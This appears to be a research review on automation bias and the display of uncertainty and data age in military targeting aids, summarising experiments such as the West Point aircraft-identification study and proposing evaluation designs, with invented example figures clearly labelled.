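In experiments with a simulated convoy, giving reasons for the software's recommendations helped in some conditions and did harm in others. The software recommended route changes to participants who were busy with several other tasks. When they knew little about the alternative route, a short reason such as "dense fog" led them to accept fewer wrong recommendations, without adding to their workload. This benefit disappeared when the display also gave the time of the report. In a second experiment, participants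 had information about both routes, and reasons did more harm than good, especially for those whose questionnaire answers suggested a tendency to complacency.

The software's reliability may explain part of the disagreement. In a 2023 study that the 2024 article describes, participants were told beforehand how reliable the software would be. Explanations helped them reject wrong advice when reliability was low, but did not remove the extra errors they made when it was high. The researchers suggest that people may not have examined the explanations closely when they expected the software to be right. This fits the other results, since Mercado's students gained most and had the least reliable software, with only five in eight recommendations correct. The pattern is tentative because the tasks differed in many other ways. If it holds, explanations will help operators least in rejecting wrong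 recommendations from a system they have good reason to trust.

More recent research indirectly supports the objection. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) found that higher trust was associated with more switches to wrong advice, so a display that raises trust without helping people spot errors could make matters worse. Designers of the invented screen might require operators to enter the date of the footage before the approval button worked, to make them think first, as some of the techniques that Raees and Papangelis reviewed in 2026 do. This would slow every approval, and some operators would soon copy the date without thinking.

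Adding more explanation does not always help either. Puscas warns that displays meant to make AI understandable add their own complexities, which can compromise human control. Bhaskara's review of five experiments found that the fullest display did not always produce the best results.

An explanation on an approval screen should above all help the operator notice a mistake. If the system nominates a lorry as a launcher, "outline matches a launcher" doesn't help, but "outline also matches a refrigerated lorry" gives the operator a reason to look at the image again. Evaluators can test this by giving some operators the explanation and others only the recommendation. The test should include wrong nominations that the explanation exposes and wrong nominations that it makes more plausible. Evaluators should count correct rejections separately for each kind, because an average could hide that the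 explanation helps with one and does harm with the other.

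## Experiments on following wrong advice

Testers plant wrong recommendations to see whether operators catch them, a method psychologists developed in the 1990s for aircraft cockpits. They gave people an automated aid, made it fail on chosen occasions, and counted how often people went along with it. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues did this with pilots of aircraft with electronic cockpits and described automation bias as a mental shortcut that replaces careful checking.

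The effect of an aid on people's behaviour is clearest in an experiment where half the participants worked without one. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes 80 students who steered a symbol with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. They had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marker, which happened 100 times. For half the students, an aid announced these events, but it missed six of them and gave wrong instructions on another six. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

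Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, even though their gauges and map showed the correct information. Overestimating the aid's accuracy can't explain these errors, because the students guessed that it was right about 82% of the time and it was actually right 94% of the time. Over all 100 events, however, students with the aid did better, giving about 89 correct responses compared with 84 for those without it.

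In a second experiment, Skitka had 48 students work alone and another 96 work in pairs. Adding a second person, who also had sums to do, made no difference to either kind of error, and neither did putting the word "Verify" beside each instruction. Students who had learned about automation bias beforehand followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events. A force that adds a second approver to a targeting team therefore can't assume that this person will catch what the first one missed.

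The engineer Mary Cummings applied the concept of automation bias to time-critical military decisions in 2004, in connection with her work on interfaces for controlling missiles. Large experiments on a military task came much later.

### Nine thousand people identify aircraft

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; journal version 2024), Horowitz and Kahn pointed out that most experiments on automation bias had been small, American and civilian. They surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The samples were representative of each country's adults, except in China and Russia, where they were representative of urban adults.

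Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's, based on the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail. They did five practice rounds with no time limit and immediate feedback, then ten test rounds, five easier and five harder. In the test rounds, they had 10 or 7 seconds for each aircraft, and some of its features were partly or completely hidden. After they answered, a "team member" offered an identification, and they could keep or change their answer.

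The researchers varied whether this advice came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and whether the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" for the task or was still in testing and training. They also made the advice right or wrong at random. These variations produced eight conditions. In a ninth, participants learned that their team couldn't reach them, and their first answer was final.

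Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. Those who got all five practice rounds wrong changed it more than 25% of the time after AI advice, compared with 18% for those who got all five right. People changed their answers most often for a human analyst described as extensively tested and trained, but when the adviser was still in training, they changed them more often for the AI than for the human.

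The "curve" in the title refers to the effect of what people already knew about AI. Horowitz and Kahn combined each person's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it into one index. The estimated chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20% at the bottom of the index, rose to 25% in the middle and fell to 16% at the top. They interpret this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their understanding of it. On this account, beginners distrust AI, people with some knowledge trust it too much, and people who know a lot come closest to the right level of trust.

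The curve is weaker evidence of automation bias than it looks. It counts every change of answer, but a change is a mistake only if the advice was wrong, so its 25% peak could include many corrected errors. Another analysis in the paper is more useful because it separates changes that corrected a wrong answer from those that made a right answer wrong. Among people who had done badly in practice, the share of corrections rose from around 50% to nearly 70% as their AI background increased.

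Most participants also weren't good at the task. They averaged 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, or 53%, when guessing would have given 50%. If someone can't tell the aircraft apart and is told that an extensively tested algorithm can, they have a good reason to accept its answer.

### The same task at West Point

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment with cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, who will become army officers. They emailed 529 cadets in a compulsory international relations course, offering a bonus of 0.1% of the course's points for taking part, and 236 completed the survey. The researchers compared them with the 702 people from the earlier survey, done in 2022, who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

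Their analysis of errors covers only AI advice in the easier rounds. In the harder rounds, one of the three features was completely hidden, so participants couldn't check the advice. The researchers sorted the remaining trials by whether the advice was right and whether participants followed it.

| Result | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Practice rounds answered correctly | 52% | 77% |
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of all easier trials with AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
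| Followed wrong advice, as a share of trials where the advice was wrong (adjusted estimate) | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Rejected right advice, as a share of all easier trials with AI advice | 45.1% | 44.4% |
| Changed their answer, according to the summary tables | 23% | 14% |
| Changed their answer, according to the text | 11.6% | 6.5% |

The second and third rows describe the same mistakes with different denominators. The cadets' 3.9% is 20 mistakes in 516 trials, but they could make this mistake only when the AI was wrong, which was in about half of those trials. If about 258 trials had wrong advice, the rate is nearly 8%. For the public, 143 mistakes in about 796 such trials make 18%. The estimates of 8.3% and 18.2% come from a regression on the 870 trials that had wrong advice and complete data, adjusted for age, sex, practice score, AI background and attitudes to AI. These estimates are a better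 measure of how often people follow wrong advice. Their 95% confidence intervals, 4.4% to 12.1% for the cadets and 15.0% to 21.3% for the public, don't overlap.

### Did cadets really reject right advice as often?

Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets were less prone to automation bias but just as prone to algorithm aversion. The conclusion about algorithm aversion depends on a doubtful way of counting, because they define following advice as changing an answer to match it. A cadet who correctly identifies an enemy aircraft and keeps that answer after the AI agrees therefore seems to count as having rejected correct advice.

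The researchers very probably did not count only the trials in which a cadet's first answer differed from the advice. If about 258 of the cadets' trials had right advice, the 229 recorded rejections make up nearly nine-tenths of them. If only disagreements had been counted, the cadets' first answers would have been wrong in at least 229 of those trials, which is very hard to believe of people who got 77% right in practice.

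A rough calculation shows how large a difference between the groups the coding could hide. It assumes that first answers in the easier rounds were as accurate as in practice, and it uses 100 trials with right advice for each group. The cadets start with 77 right answers and 23 wrong ones. The published counts suggest that they changed about 11 answers to match the advice, so they rejected it about 12 times, but the coding counts all 89 unchanged answers as rejections. The public start with 52 right answers and 48 wrong ones and change about 10, so they rejected the advice about 38 times, but the coding counts 90 rejections. On these assumptions, the public rejected right advice about three times as often as the cadets, but the coded totals are almost the same.

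The true figures may be less dramatic, since the calculation assumes that exactly half the advice was right. But the published percentages can't support the claim that military education has no effect on algorithm aversion, or that aversion was far more common than automation bias in both groups. Kahn and colleagues warn that their measure can't fully separate distrust of the AI from confidence in a first answer. They could resolve this by reporting results for only the trials in which the AI contradicted the participant.

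The same correction would probably widen the gap in commission errors. Wrong advice conflicts with a person's first answer only when that answer was right. The cadets were probably right more often, so they had more chances to abandon a correct answer, yet they did so less often.

The last two rows of the table conflict, and the paper doesn't explain why. For both groups, the rates in the text are about half those in the summary tables. The tables leave out the rounds without advice, in which nobody could change an answer, but including them would lower the public's 23% only to about 20%, which is too little to explain the gap. Perhaps the text counts only some of the changes, such as those in one direction. In both versions, the cadets changed their answers roughly 60% as often as the public, so the comparison between the groups holds, but neither set of rates is safe to quote alone.

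Subject to that caution, the rates in the text also show a difference between cadets and the public. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser was described as extensively tested and in 4.6% when it was described as still in training. The public's rates were nearly the same (11.7% and 11.4%). The researchers take the cadets' response as a sign of justified confidence, and paying attention to test history is sensible. In this experiment, though, the description had no connection with whether the advice was right. How well such descriptions protect an officer who relies on them depends on the quality of the testing behind them.

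### A robot that disagrees at random

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports much higher rates of deference. In a simulated drone mission, participants saw eight aerial pictures of buildings for 0.65 seconds each, all marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilian allies. They then saw one of the pictures again without its symbol, and had to say which symbol it had carried and how sure they were. After a robot gave its opinion, they answered again and then decided whether to fire a missile.

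The robot disagreed with the participant in half of the 12 trials, regardless of which answer was correct, so its opinion was worthless. It had introduced itself as fallible, but participants got no feedback that might have shown them how unreliable it was. To make them take the task seriously, the researchers showed them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage from a drone strike.

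| When the robot disagreed | 135 students | 423 people online |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their identification | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Reversed the decision on whether to kill | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Accuracy of all first answers | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy after the disagreement | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The online participants' final answers were less accurate than chance. The students responded similarly whether the robot stood in the room or appeared on a screen, and online, a talking humanoid was only slightly more persuasive than a machine that displayed its answer in a text box (67.9% against 65.1%). People who changed their minds had initially been less confident (about 49 or 50 on a 100-point scale) than those who kept their original answer (66 or 67). Participants in both experiments were less willing to change an identification from ally to enemy than from enemy to ally.

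These rates are far above those at West Point partly because Holbrook and colleagues count only disagreements. The task also gave participants nothing to check, because the symbol had disappeared, leaving only a fading memory. Much of this deference would not count as automation bias under the definition that Jovchevski and colleagues use, which requires easily available contrary evidence. Deferring would even have been reasonable if the robot had been as good as people assumed. The online participants rated its ability at the task at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9. They mistakenly believed in a skill they had never seen the robot demonstrate, which is also a risk when a unit receives new targeting software. Holbrook and colleagues say that their task does not resemble real military threat-detection procedures.

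Military students can also be easy to sway, at least on moral questions. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US cadets worked for three months with either a robot or a human adviser in a simulated command post. They then had to choose how many soldiers and how many civilians would die in an imaginary war. When the adviser recommended the fewest deaths overall, which meant sacrificing civilians, 30 of the 62 changed their choice. When it then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of those 30 changed again.

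Cadets changed their first choice about as often after advice from the robot (49%) as from the human (48%), although several wrote that they didn't trust a computer's morals. The dilemma had no right answer, so these changes weren't errors. The experiment also had no group that answered twice without advice, so it is unclear how many cadets would have changed their minds anyway. The results are still a reason not to read the West Point study as proof that military students resist advice in general.

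### From the laboratory to the battlefield

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI made the cadets more careful, though they say they can't prove it. Nobody randomly assigned young people to West Point or a civilian university. The cadets may have been more careful before they arrived, and those who answered the email may have been more careful than those who ignored it. The public sample came from nine countries and the cadets from an American academy, and the regression doesn't adjust for nationality.

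Skill at recognising aircraft is another possible explanation. A cadet who can see that the tail has the wrong shape has a reason to reject the advice, whatever they think of AI. The regression adjusts for practice scores, but these measure skill poorly because someone guessing on five questions with two possible answers each would get at least four right about 19% of the time. AI background did not predict mistakes in the regression, which is some evidence against the idea that the cadets did better because they knew more about AI.

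The three years between the surveys also matter. ChatGPT appeared at the end of 2022, and by 2025 many people had seen AI make mistakes while sounding confident. The researchers reply that the aircraft task hadn't changed and that the average person still knew little about AI, but they accept that the cadets were more familiar with AI partly because of the tools that had spread since 2022. On balance, the cadets disagreed that AI is more accurate than humans, while the earlier public sample agreed. Surveying a new public sample would be cheap and would show how much of this gap is due to the date.

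The study also measured only commission errors. Participants couldn't revisit their answer when no advice arrived, so the study couldn't show whether a lack of advice made them less watchful. The results therefore apply, if at all, to people who approve recommendations, not to supervisors. The best figures here on what happens when an aid gives no alert still come from Skitka's students, who missed about 40% of the events that the aid failed to report.

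How far these results apply to real operators is in dispute, and Horowitz and Kahn's own position has shifted. In 2023, they defended the use of a public sample partly by arguing that there was no reason to expect military personnel to do this task differently. Their 2026 study with Laura Resnick Samotin found that cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public. Cadets may in turn be a poor guide to how a sergeant at a console or a colonel who signs off targets would behave, so the three researchers call for experiments with non-commissioned officers, other branches and mid-career officers.

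Some evidence suggests that laboratory experiments overstate automation bias. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, compared experiments in which people analysed data with help from AI. Nine found automation bias and four did not. Five of the nine recruited online crowd workers, who earn more by finishing quickly and had no stake in the outcome. Three of the nine gave experts a task from their own work and found much weaker evidence of bias. All four experiments that found no bias also used experts on realistic tasks.

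This is a good reason not to apply the 67% from the robot experiment to a targeting team. But the review covers civilian work in fields such as medicine, and a comparison of 13 studies that differ in many ways can't show that expertise was the cause. Wrong advice also sometimes misled experts, including the pathologists and the doctors in Pakistan. One of Mosier's studies found that experienced pilots were more likely to make omission errors.

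Laboratory experiments can also make people look more careful than they would be at work. The aircraft survey took the cadets about 12 minutes, too short for boredom or habit to set in. Its AI was right only half the time, whereas a military would deploy software that is right far more often. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Participants in the aircraft and robot experiments also answered before they received the advice, and according to Ziadeh and Knoche, people rely on AI more when they see its recommendation first.

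Because the experiments have errors in both directions, they are more useful for comparing conditions than for predicting how many wrong targets a unit would approve. Random assignment makes it reasonable to conclude that Skitka's aid caused people to miss events. But a rate such as 8.3% applies to cadets working with aircraft silhouettes and an AI that was wrong half the time, so a force that needs a rate for its own operators has to measure it on its own system.

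Participants in the aircraft and robot experiments also decided alone, while a real operator works in an organisation whose rules may determine the decision in advance. In their Georgetown study, Kahn and colleagues argue that organisations can build automation bias into their training, doctrine and procedures. If a unit's procedures require operators to accept any nomination above a certain score, an operator may approve a wrong nomination on duty that they would have rejected in a laboratory. The West Point paper treats this as a fault of the organisation, not as automation bias in the individual, and suggests studying it through experiments with whole teams.

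## Experiments on showing uncertainty and data age

A nomination's score often measures only how well the sensor data match a pattern. A unit that orders its operators to accept every nomination above a certain score assumes that the score accounts for everything that could be wrong with the target.

### Four doubts behind one percentage

The invented approval screen showed "Launcher 94%" for an object beside a warehouse in a port. An operator reading that line could be unsure of four things, each with its own remedy:

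| What is uncertain | At the port | What would reduce the doubt |
|---|---|---|
| What the object is | It may be a refrigerated lorry | A sharper image or a different sensor |
| Where it is | The drone's position fix may be 30 metres off | A second fix |
| Whether the software suits the conditions | Its developers tested it in open country | Trials in ports |
| Whether the record is still true | The footage is two days old | A new look at the site |

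Chung and Wark (2016), in *Visualising Uncertainty for Decision Support*, a review from Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, list 11 kinds of uncertainty, including "currency", their word for data age. *A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification* (2022) describes further problems with software that combines several sensors. It may be unclear which object a reading belongs to, the sources may contradict each other, and the object may be of a type missing from the list of possibilities. For example, software that can choose only between a launcher and a lorry will still produce a score when the object is a crane.

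A rough calculation shows how much the 94% leaves out. Suppose it is the chance of a correct identification in conditions like those of the developers' trials, and there is a 20% chance that the port is different enough to cut the software's accuracy to 60%. The chance that the object was a launcher is then 0.8 × 94% + 0.2 × 60%, or about 87%. If launchers stay in one place for two days only 30% of the time, the chance that a launcher is still there is 0.3 × 87%, or about 26%. Showing 26% on the screen would be better than showing 94%, but the operator still couldn't tell whether to ask for a sharper image or a newer one.

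The 94% score may also be miscalibrated. Testers can check this the same way they check an operator's stated confidence. If only 150 of 200 nominations with scores close to 94% were correct, the software's real accuracy at that score is 75%. That figure applies only to the places and targets in the sample.

*Learning to Trust* (2026) describes a way to test whether operators can learn to correct for a misleading confidence score. People did a visual task online, then used the confidence an AI displayed to judge whether its assessment was right. The researchers varied how the AI's confidence was related to its accuracy, and made it right exactly half the time so that nobody could beat chance by always agreeing with it. They told participants neither of these things but gave them feedback after every judgment. A force could copy this design with its own software, though its operators would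 rarely get such prompt feedback at work.

People may also react differently to the same score depending on the label beside it. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), participants judged whether statements were true or deceptive, with advice from an AI that was right either 54% or 89% of the time and showed one of five levels of confidence. As the title indicates, they wrongly rejected confident judgments that a statement was deceptive. "Hostile" is also an accusation, and participants in the robot experiment by Holbrook and colleagues were less willing to reclassify an ally as an enemy than an enemy as an ally. Testers should therefore report separately how operators respond to "hostile, 94%" and "friendly, 94%".

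### Telling people how reliable an aid is

In some combat-identification aids, the soldier's rifle sends out a signal and a transponder on a friendly soldier replies. Bryant and Smith (2011), in *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification*, simulated such an aid for the Canadian defence department. A blue light on the rifle came on only when the player aimed at a friend. They point out that the aid is less useful where enemies and civilians are close together, because the light stays dark for both.

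A soldier can't tell from a single reliability figure how likely a dark light is to mean an enemy. Suppose the light fails to come on for 20% of friends. If a soldier meets 50 friends and 50 enemies, it stays dark for 10 friends and all 50 enemies, so a dark light means an enemy 83% of the time. If the soldier meets 90 friends and 10 enemies, it stays dark for 18 friends and all 10 enemies, so a dark light means an enemy only 36% of the time. A soldier who learned to trust the dark light in the first setting would shoot many friends in the second, even though the aid is equally reliable in both.

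Researchers have used response bias to measure how much people rely on a simulated aid of this kind. If disclosure works, people who are told that a dark light means an enemy only 36% of the time should be more reluctant to shoot than people who are not told.

At least one study used live fire. In *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability on Infantry*, 12 military police soldiers took part in shooting scenarios with an identification aid that was either 100% or 60% reliable, while wearing goggles that let through different amounts of light. Both the goggles and the aid's reliability significantly affected the soldiers' decisions. This is good evidence that an unreliable aid matters when soldiers fire live rounds, but it does not show that telling them about the unreliability helps.

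A civilian experiment gives some reason to doubt that disclosing an AI's accuracy is enough to make people rely on it appropriately. Participants in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) learned that an AI had been right about 76% of the time. They answered alone, saw the AI's answer, and then saw an explanation. Their accuracy rose to 49.8% with the AI's answer and was 48.8% after the explanation, although their confidence had grown. If the AI did as well on these questions as in the past, copying it would have scored about 76%, so participants evidently underused it. People who were surer of their first answer were less likely to adopt a conflicting one, with about 42% lower odds for each extra point of confidence. The reported statistics imply that there were only about 27 participants.

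A figure for past accuracy also doesn't reflect the case on the screen. In the West Point experiment, Kahn and colleagues labelled advisers "high confidence" or "low confidence" according to their testing history, so a cadet got the same description whether the aircraft's tail was visible or hidden. An operator needs both the system's record and some sign of how hard the current case is.

Coaching people about their trust doesn't seem to be a substitute for a more transparent display. In *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), feedback intended to calibrate participants' trust didn't make their use of an automated aid more accurate, and combining it with a more transparent display brought no further benefit.

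### Blurred icons, circles and threat bars

Designers can show uncertainty through a symbol's appearance instead of a number. Finger and Bisantz (2002), in *Utilizing graphical formats to convey uncertainty in a decisionmaking task*, tested this on a simulated radar screen. They first checked that people could order degraded or blended icons from surely friendly to surely hostile. In a second study, participants classified contacts as hostile or friendly using degraded icons, degraded icons with a printed probability, or ordinary icons with a printed probability.

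Participants who had only the degraded icons did better on some measures than those with the other displays and equally well on the rest. Chung and Wark suggest that adding the number may have overloaded people. The experiment shows that people can read a blurred icon, but every icon in it stood for uncertainty about identity. On a real map, a blurred symbol might equally mean a doubtful position or an old report. Kirschenbaum, Trafton and colleagues (2014), in *Visualizing Uncertainty*, compare the result with similar improvements in a submarine-location task and note that both tasks were spatial, so a method that suits position may not suit age.

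In *Effects of visualizing uncertainty on decision-making in a target identification scenario* (2014), an air-defence study, Riveiro and colleagues had 22 experienced air traffic operators identify and prioritise objects from imperfect sensor data. Chung and Wark report that there were 119 objects in all. One group saw translucent circles around uncertain positions, lines whose thickness showed the accuracy of readings such as altitude, and a quality score from 0 to 1 for each track. The other group saw the data without these additions.

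Operators with the uncertainty display needed fewer attempts to reach a final identification, and they reported no extra workload. They also called more objects hostile or suspect and gave them higher priority. Neither their accuracy nor their confidence improved significantly. The researchers think that experts may assume the worst when safety is at stake and they can see that the data are poor. That is sensible if the object might be a missile heading for a ship, but it brings the crew closer to shooting the object down if it is an airliner. A buyer who expects an uncertainty display to make operators hold their fire should test whether it makes them more likely to shoot.

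The US Army ran a similar test with soldiers, reported in *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition* (Gardony, Whitig and Okano, 2024). It put 36 soldiers in a virtual street, where a figure in uniform walked towards them. The soldiers had to decide from its camouflage whether it was friend or enemy, while watching the windows for a civilian. In one condition, the software drew only a box around the figure. In the others, a bar or a row of ten dots above the box also showed the software's changing estimate of the threat. Eight filled dots, for example, meant roughly an 80% chance that the figure was an enemy.

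In the 29 soldiers whose data the researchers kept, the bar and dots made little difference to errors overall. The worrying result concerns figures with clear camouflage that started far away, at 75 metres:

| Display | "Enemy" answers that were wrong | "Friendly" answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Box only | 18% | 38% |
| Box and bar | 39% | 39% |
| Box and dots | 33% | 37% |

With only the box, soldiers were cautious about calling a distant figure an enemy. The bar and dots seem to have removed that caution without reducing errors in "friendly" answers. The margins of error are wide, and the interval printed for the bar's 39% doesn't contain that number, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

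Gardony and colleagues conclude that soldiers trusted the display more when they had trouble seeing the target. But the software's estimate was also worst when the figure was far away and improved as the figure approached, so soldiers who waited would have had both a better estimate and a better view. The researchers had added game elements, including a running score, to make people decide faster, and the average answer took 3.3 seconds, compared with 15.7 in their previous study. The display might do less harm to soldiers who have time to wait.

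Operators also have to notice the uncertainty. *Analyzing the Impact of Improved Situational Awareness on Command and Control System* (2025) compared two ways of showing, on a military map, the probability that target-recognition software had identified an object correctly. One put the probability in a permanent label, and the other used a dot that revealed the details when the user pointed at it. In a simulated mission with pauses for questions, users understood the situation best with the label, because they didn't have to look for the number. The sample was small, but the result fits the earlier concern about putting dates on a second page that nobody opens.

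### When the map is ten seconds late

Blue-force tracking shows friendly units as blue dots on a digital map. The dots are always slightly out of date because each unit has to report its position over a network. In the 2003 Iraq war, troops using the US Army's main system found their own positions took 10 to 15 seconds to update, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Better "Blue Force" Tracking*.

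Bryant and Smith tested how such a delay affects people deciding whether to shoot. In their first experiment, 24 participants played an infantry soldier with the rifle light, a hand-held tracking map, or neither. Both devices helped them shoot more enemies and fewer friends, and the devices did not differ significantly on either measure.

The second experiment used only the map, again with 24 people, one of whom the researchers later excluded for poor performance. Everyone played four rounds in the same order. The map was up to date in the first and last rounds. In the second, it lagged by 10 seconds and nobody told the players. It lagged again in the third, but the players knew.

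Participants hit more than 90% of enemies in every round. They shot significantly more friends when the map lagged, and the warning made no significant difference. When the map was up to date again, their performance returned to its starting level, so tiredness is an unlikely explanation for the extra errors.

Knowing about a delay may not help much because the knowledge is hard to use. A person walking at 5 km/h covers about 14 metres in 10 seconds, enough to come round the corner of a building. The player sees a figure in the street, but the map shows no friend there because the blue dot is still behind the building. To use the warning, the player has to look for nearby dots and work out which of them could have reached the street, all before a possible enemy fires. The results fit this account, since participants were much more willing to shoot when the map lagged, as if they took an empty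 spot on the map as evidence of an enemy.

The fixed order of the rounds weakens the comparison between playing with and without a warning. By the time the players were told about the delay, they had already played a round with it, and may have noticed it or formed habits that a warning couldn't undo. Bryant and Smith could have told half the players in the second round and the other half in the third. Their volunteers were staff of the research centre, students and other local recruits, and trained soldiers might use the warning better. The experiment also had no round without a map, so it can't show whether a late map is worse than none.

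Other Canadian experiments were more encouraging. Ho, Tombu and colleagues conclude in *Blue force tracking for dismounted soldiers* that tracking supports a mission even when it is not perfectly accurate. Their participants located and mapped friendly forces equally well with accurate and inaccurate trackers, though they felt more confident with the accurate ones. These results are compatible with the earlier ones if the tasks require different levels of precision. An error of 14 metres hardly matters when a soldier is marking a platoon's position on a map, but it can be fatal when the soldier has to identify one person at the end of a street.

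Bryant and Smith chose 10 seconds partly because earlier exercises had treated it as a target for timely updates, and updates less than 10 seconds apart had counted as timely for ground vehicles. A force can't set a maximum age for position data without specifying what the operator will use the data for.

### How quickly a record becomes wrong

Suppose a drone last saw a vehicle three minutes ago, driving at 40 km/h. Since then it may have travelled 40 × 3/60 = 2 kilometres. If it could have gone in any direction, it is somewhere in a circle of about 12.6 square kilometres. After six minutes, the radius is 4 kilometres and the area is about 50 square kilometres, so doubling the age of the sighting quadruples the area to search. A symbol that marks the vehicle to within 30 metres shows only where it was when the drone saw it.

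The relevant age is the sighting's age at impact. If a sighting is already three minutes old, the operator takes two more minutes to approve the target and the munition flies for four, the sighting will be nine minutes old at impact and the vehicle could be 6 kilometres away. Unless another sensor finds the vehicle again, a display that shows "3 min" understates the relevant age by two-thirds.

Records of fixed sites go out of date as people change how they use the buildings. If 2% of sites change use each year, and none change back, the share with the same use after ten years is 0.98^10, or about 82%. In a list of 1,000 ten-year-old records, about 183 would therefore be wrong, even if all of them were correct when analysts compiled the list.

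The result depends heavily on the yearly rate, which is invented here. At 0.5% a year, about 5% of ten-year-old records would be wrong, and at 5% a year, about 40% would be. A force could estimate the rate by checking a random sample of old records against new images. If 36 of 200 ten-year-old records were wrong, the yearly rate would be about 2%. The rate would probably be higher in a war, when people flee and armies and aid agencies take over buildings.

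A single age limit for all targets therefore makes little sense. At the 2% rate, a force that accepts a 5% chance that a site has changed use should check it again after about two and a half years. If the force wants to know the position of a vehicle moving at 40 km/h to within 50 metres, a sighting is too old after four and a half seconds. A warning after 24 hours would come far too late for the vehicle and far too early for most of the buildings.

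### Testing displays of data age

A test with old target records could show which display helps operators most. In this invented design, 120 operators each review 100 nominated sites, and the testers randomly assign 30 operators to each of four displays:

- a plain timestamp, such as "Last verified: March 2016"
- a symbol that fades as the record ages
- an alert that says nobody has verified the site for ten years
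- a required re-check, in which the operator has to open the latest image and record what it shows before the approval button works.

Ten of the 100 records are seeded errors, which are old and wrong because the site has changed use. Another 20 are old but still correct, so that operators can't get a perfect score by rejecting everything old. The testers add 10 recent records that are wrong for a different reason, such as a misread image, to see whether attention to dates distracts operators from other errors. The remaining 60 are recent and correct. Whichever display they have, operators can open a recent image of every site, so they have the means to find every change.

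Testers then measure whether operators notice that a record is out of date, whether they approve it anyway, and how long they take. They can establish what an operator noticed from a log of opened images and by going through the decisions with the operator afterwards. The results might look like this:

| Display | Wrong old records noticed | Wrong old records approved | Correct old records rejected | Time per record |
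|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timestamp | 35% | 68% | 5% | 20 seconds |
| Fading symbol | 50% | 55% | 12% | 21 seconds |
| Alert | 90% | 45% | 20% | 24 seconds |
| Required re-check | 95% | 8% | 6% | 75 seconds |

With the alert, operators noticed 90% of the wrong records but approved 45%, so they must have approved at least 35% after noticing the problem. A louder alert wouldn't change that. Testers who measured only what operators noticed would miss it, and would rate the alert almost as highly as the re-check. In these figures the re-check works much better, because operators see what has changed and not just that time has passed. But a team with 1,000 records would need about 21 hours of work with the re-check, compared with under 7 with the alert, so a commander in a hurry might be tempted to switch the re-check off.

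Some operators may think a faint symbol means that the object is unimportant, or that the software is unsure what it is, when the fading shows that the data is old. Average scores could hide this misunderstanding, so testers should ask operators what the fading means before looking at the scores. They should also check that nobody overlooks a faint symbol for a hospital or a friendly unit, which operators need to see however old the data is.

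### Too many warnings

An alert on every ten-year-old record would appear on all 1,000 sites in the earlier example, although about 817 of them haven't changed. An operator who investigated each alert would find nothing wrong about four times out of five, and would have good reason to start dismissing the alerts. An operator with this alert fatigue may still understand that old records can be wrong.

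A more selective alert could respond to signs of change. Suppose software compares old and new images and flags 90% of the sites that have changed use, along with 10% of those that haven't. It would produce about 165 correct alerts and 82 false ones, so about two in three alerts would be correct. It would also miss about 18 changed sites, and operators who had got used to the alerts might stop checking sites without them. The test should therefore include changes that the software misses.

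Fatigue takes time to develop, so almost any alert will look effective in a half-hour session with ten stale records. Testers could run the sessions over several shifts and compare how operators treat the first 50 alerts and the last 50. They should include the commanders who approve the list, since a warning achieves little if someone with authority overrides it to save time. Senior officers reportedly did this before the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, according to the CNN investigation that Aydogan (2026) summarises in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*.

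Clutter limits how much a display can show at once. Permanent labels worked best in the small study of military maps, but 200 labels with an identity, a probability, a position error and a date would cover the map. Chung and Wark warn that people may misjudge the benefit of extra detail. They describe an experiment by Omodei and colleagues in which participants with more detailed information believed they had done better but made worse decisions, perhaps because they spent their time gathering information instead of attending to what mattered.

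One compromise is to keep a record's age on screen only when it exceeds the limit for that kind of target, and to put the other details one click away. The age would then appear on a vehicle's symbol within seconds, but might not appear on a bridge's for years. Testers should try this on a map as crowded as the one operators will use, because operators who all notice a label among 10 symbols may miss it among 200.

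## Realistic scenario and operational tests

Operators usually face other problems besides a crowded map, such as a failing video link and a commander pressing for a quick strike. A scenario test measures how many wrong targets a whole team approves during a simulated mission under these conditions. An operational test does the same with the real system.

### Building a scenario

The people tested should come from the units that will use the system and have no more training than those units normally get. Each person should do their usual job in the test, so that testers can see whether a fact that only the analyst knows reaches the commander in time.

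Communications often fail in ways that are easy to miss. Testers can freeze a video feed on its last frame and measure how long it takes anyone to notice. They should also make some civilian vehicles on the map behave like military ones, because if every civilian vehicle looks harmless, a team can do well by approving attacks on whatever looks threatening.

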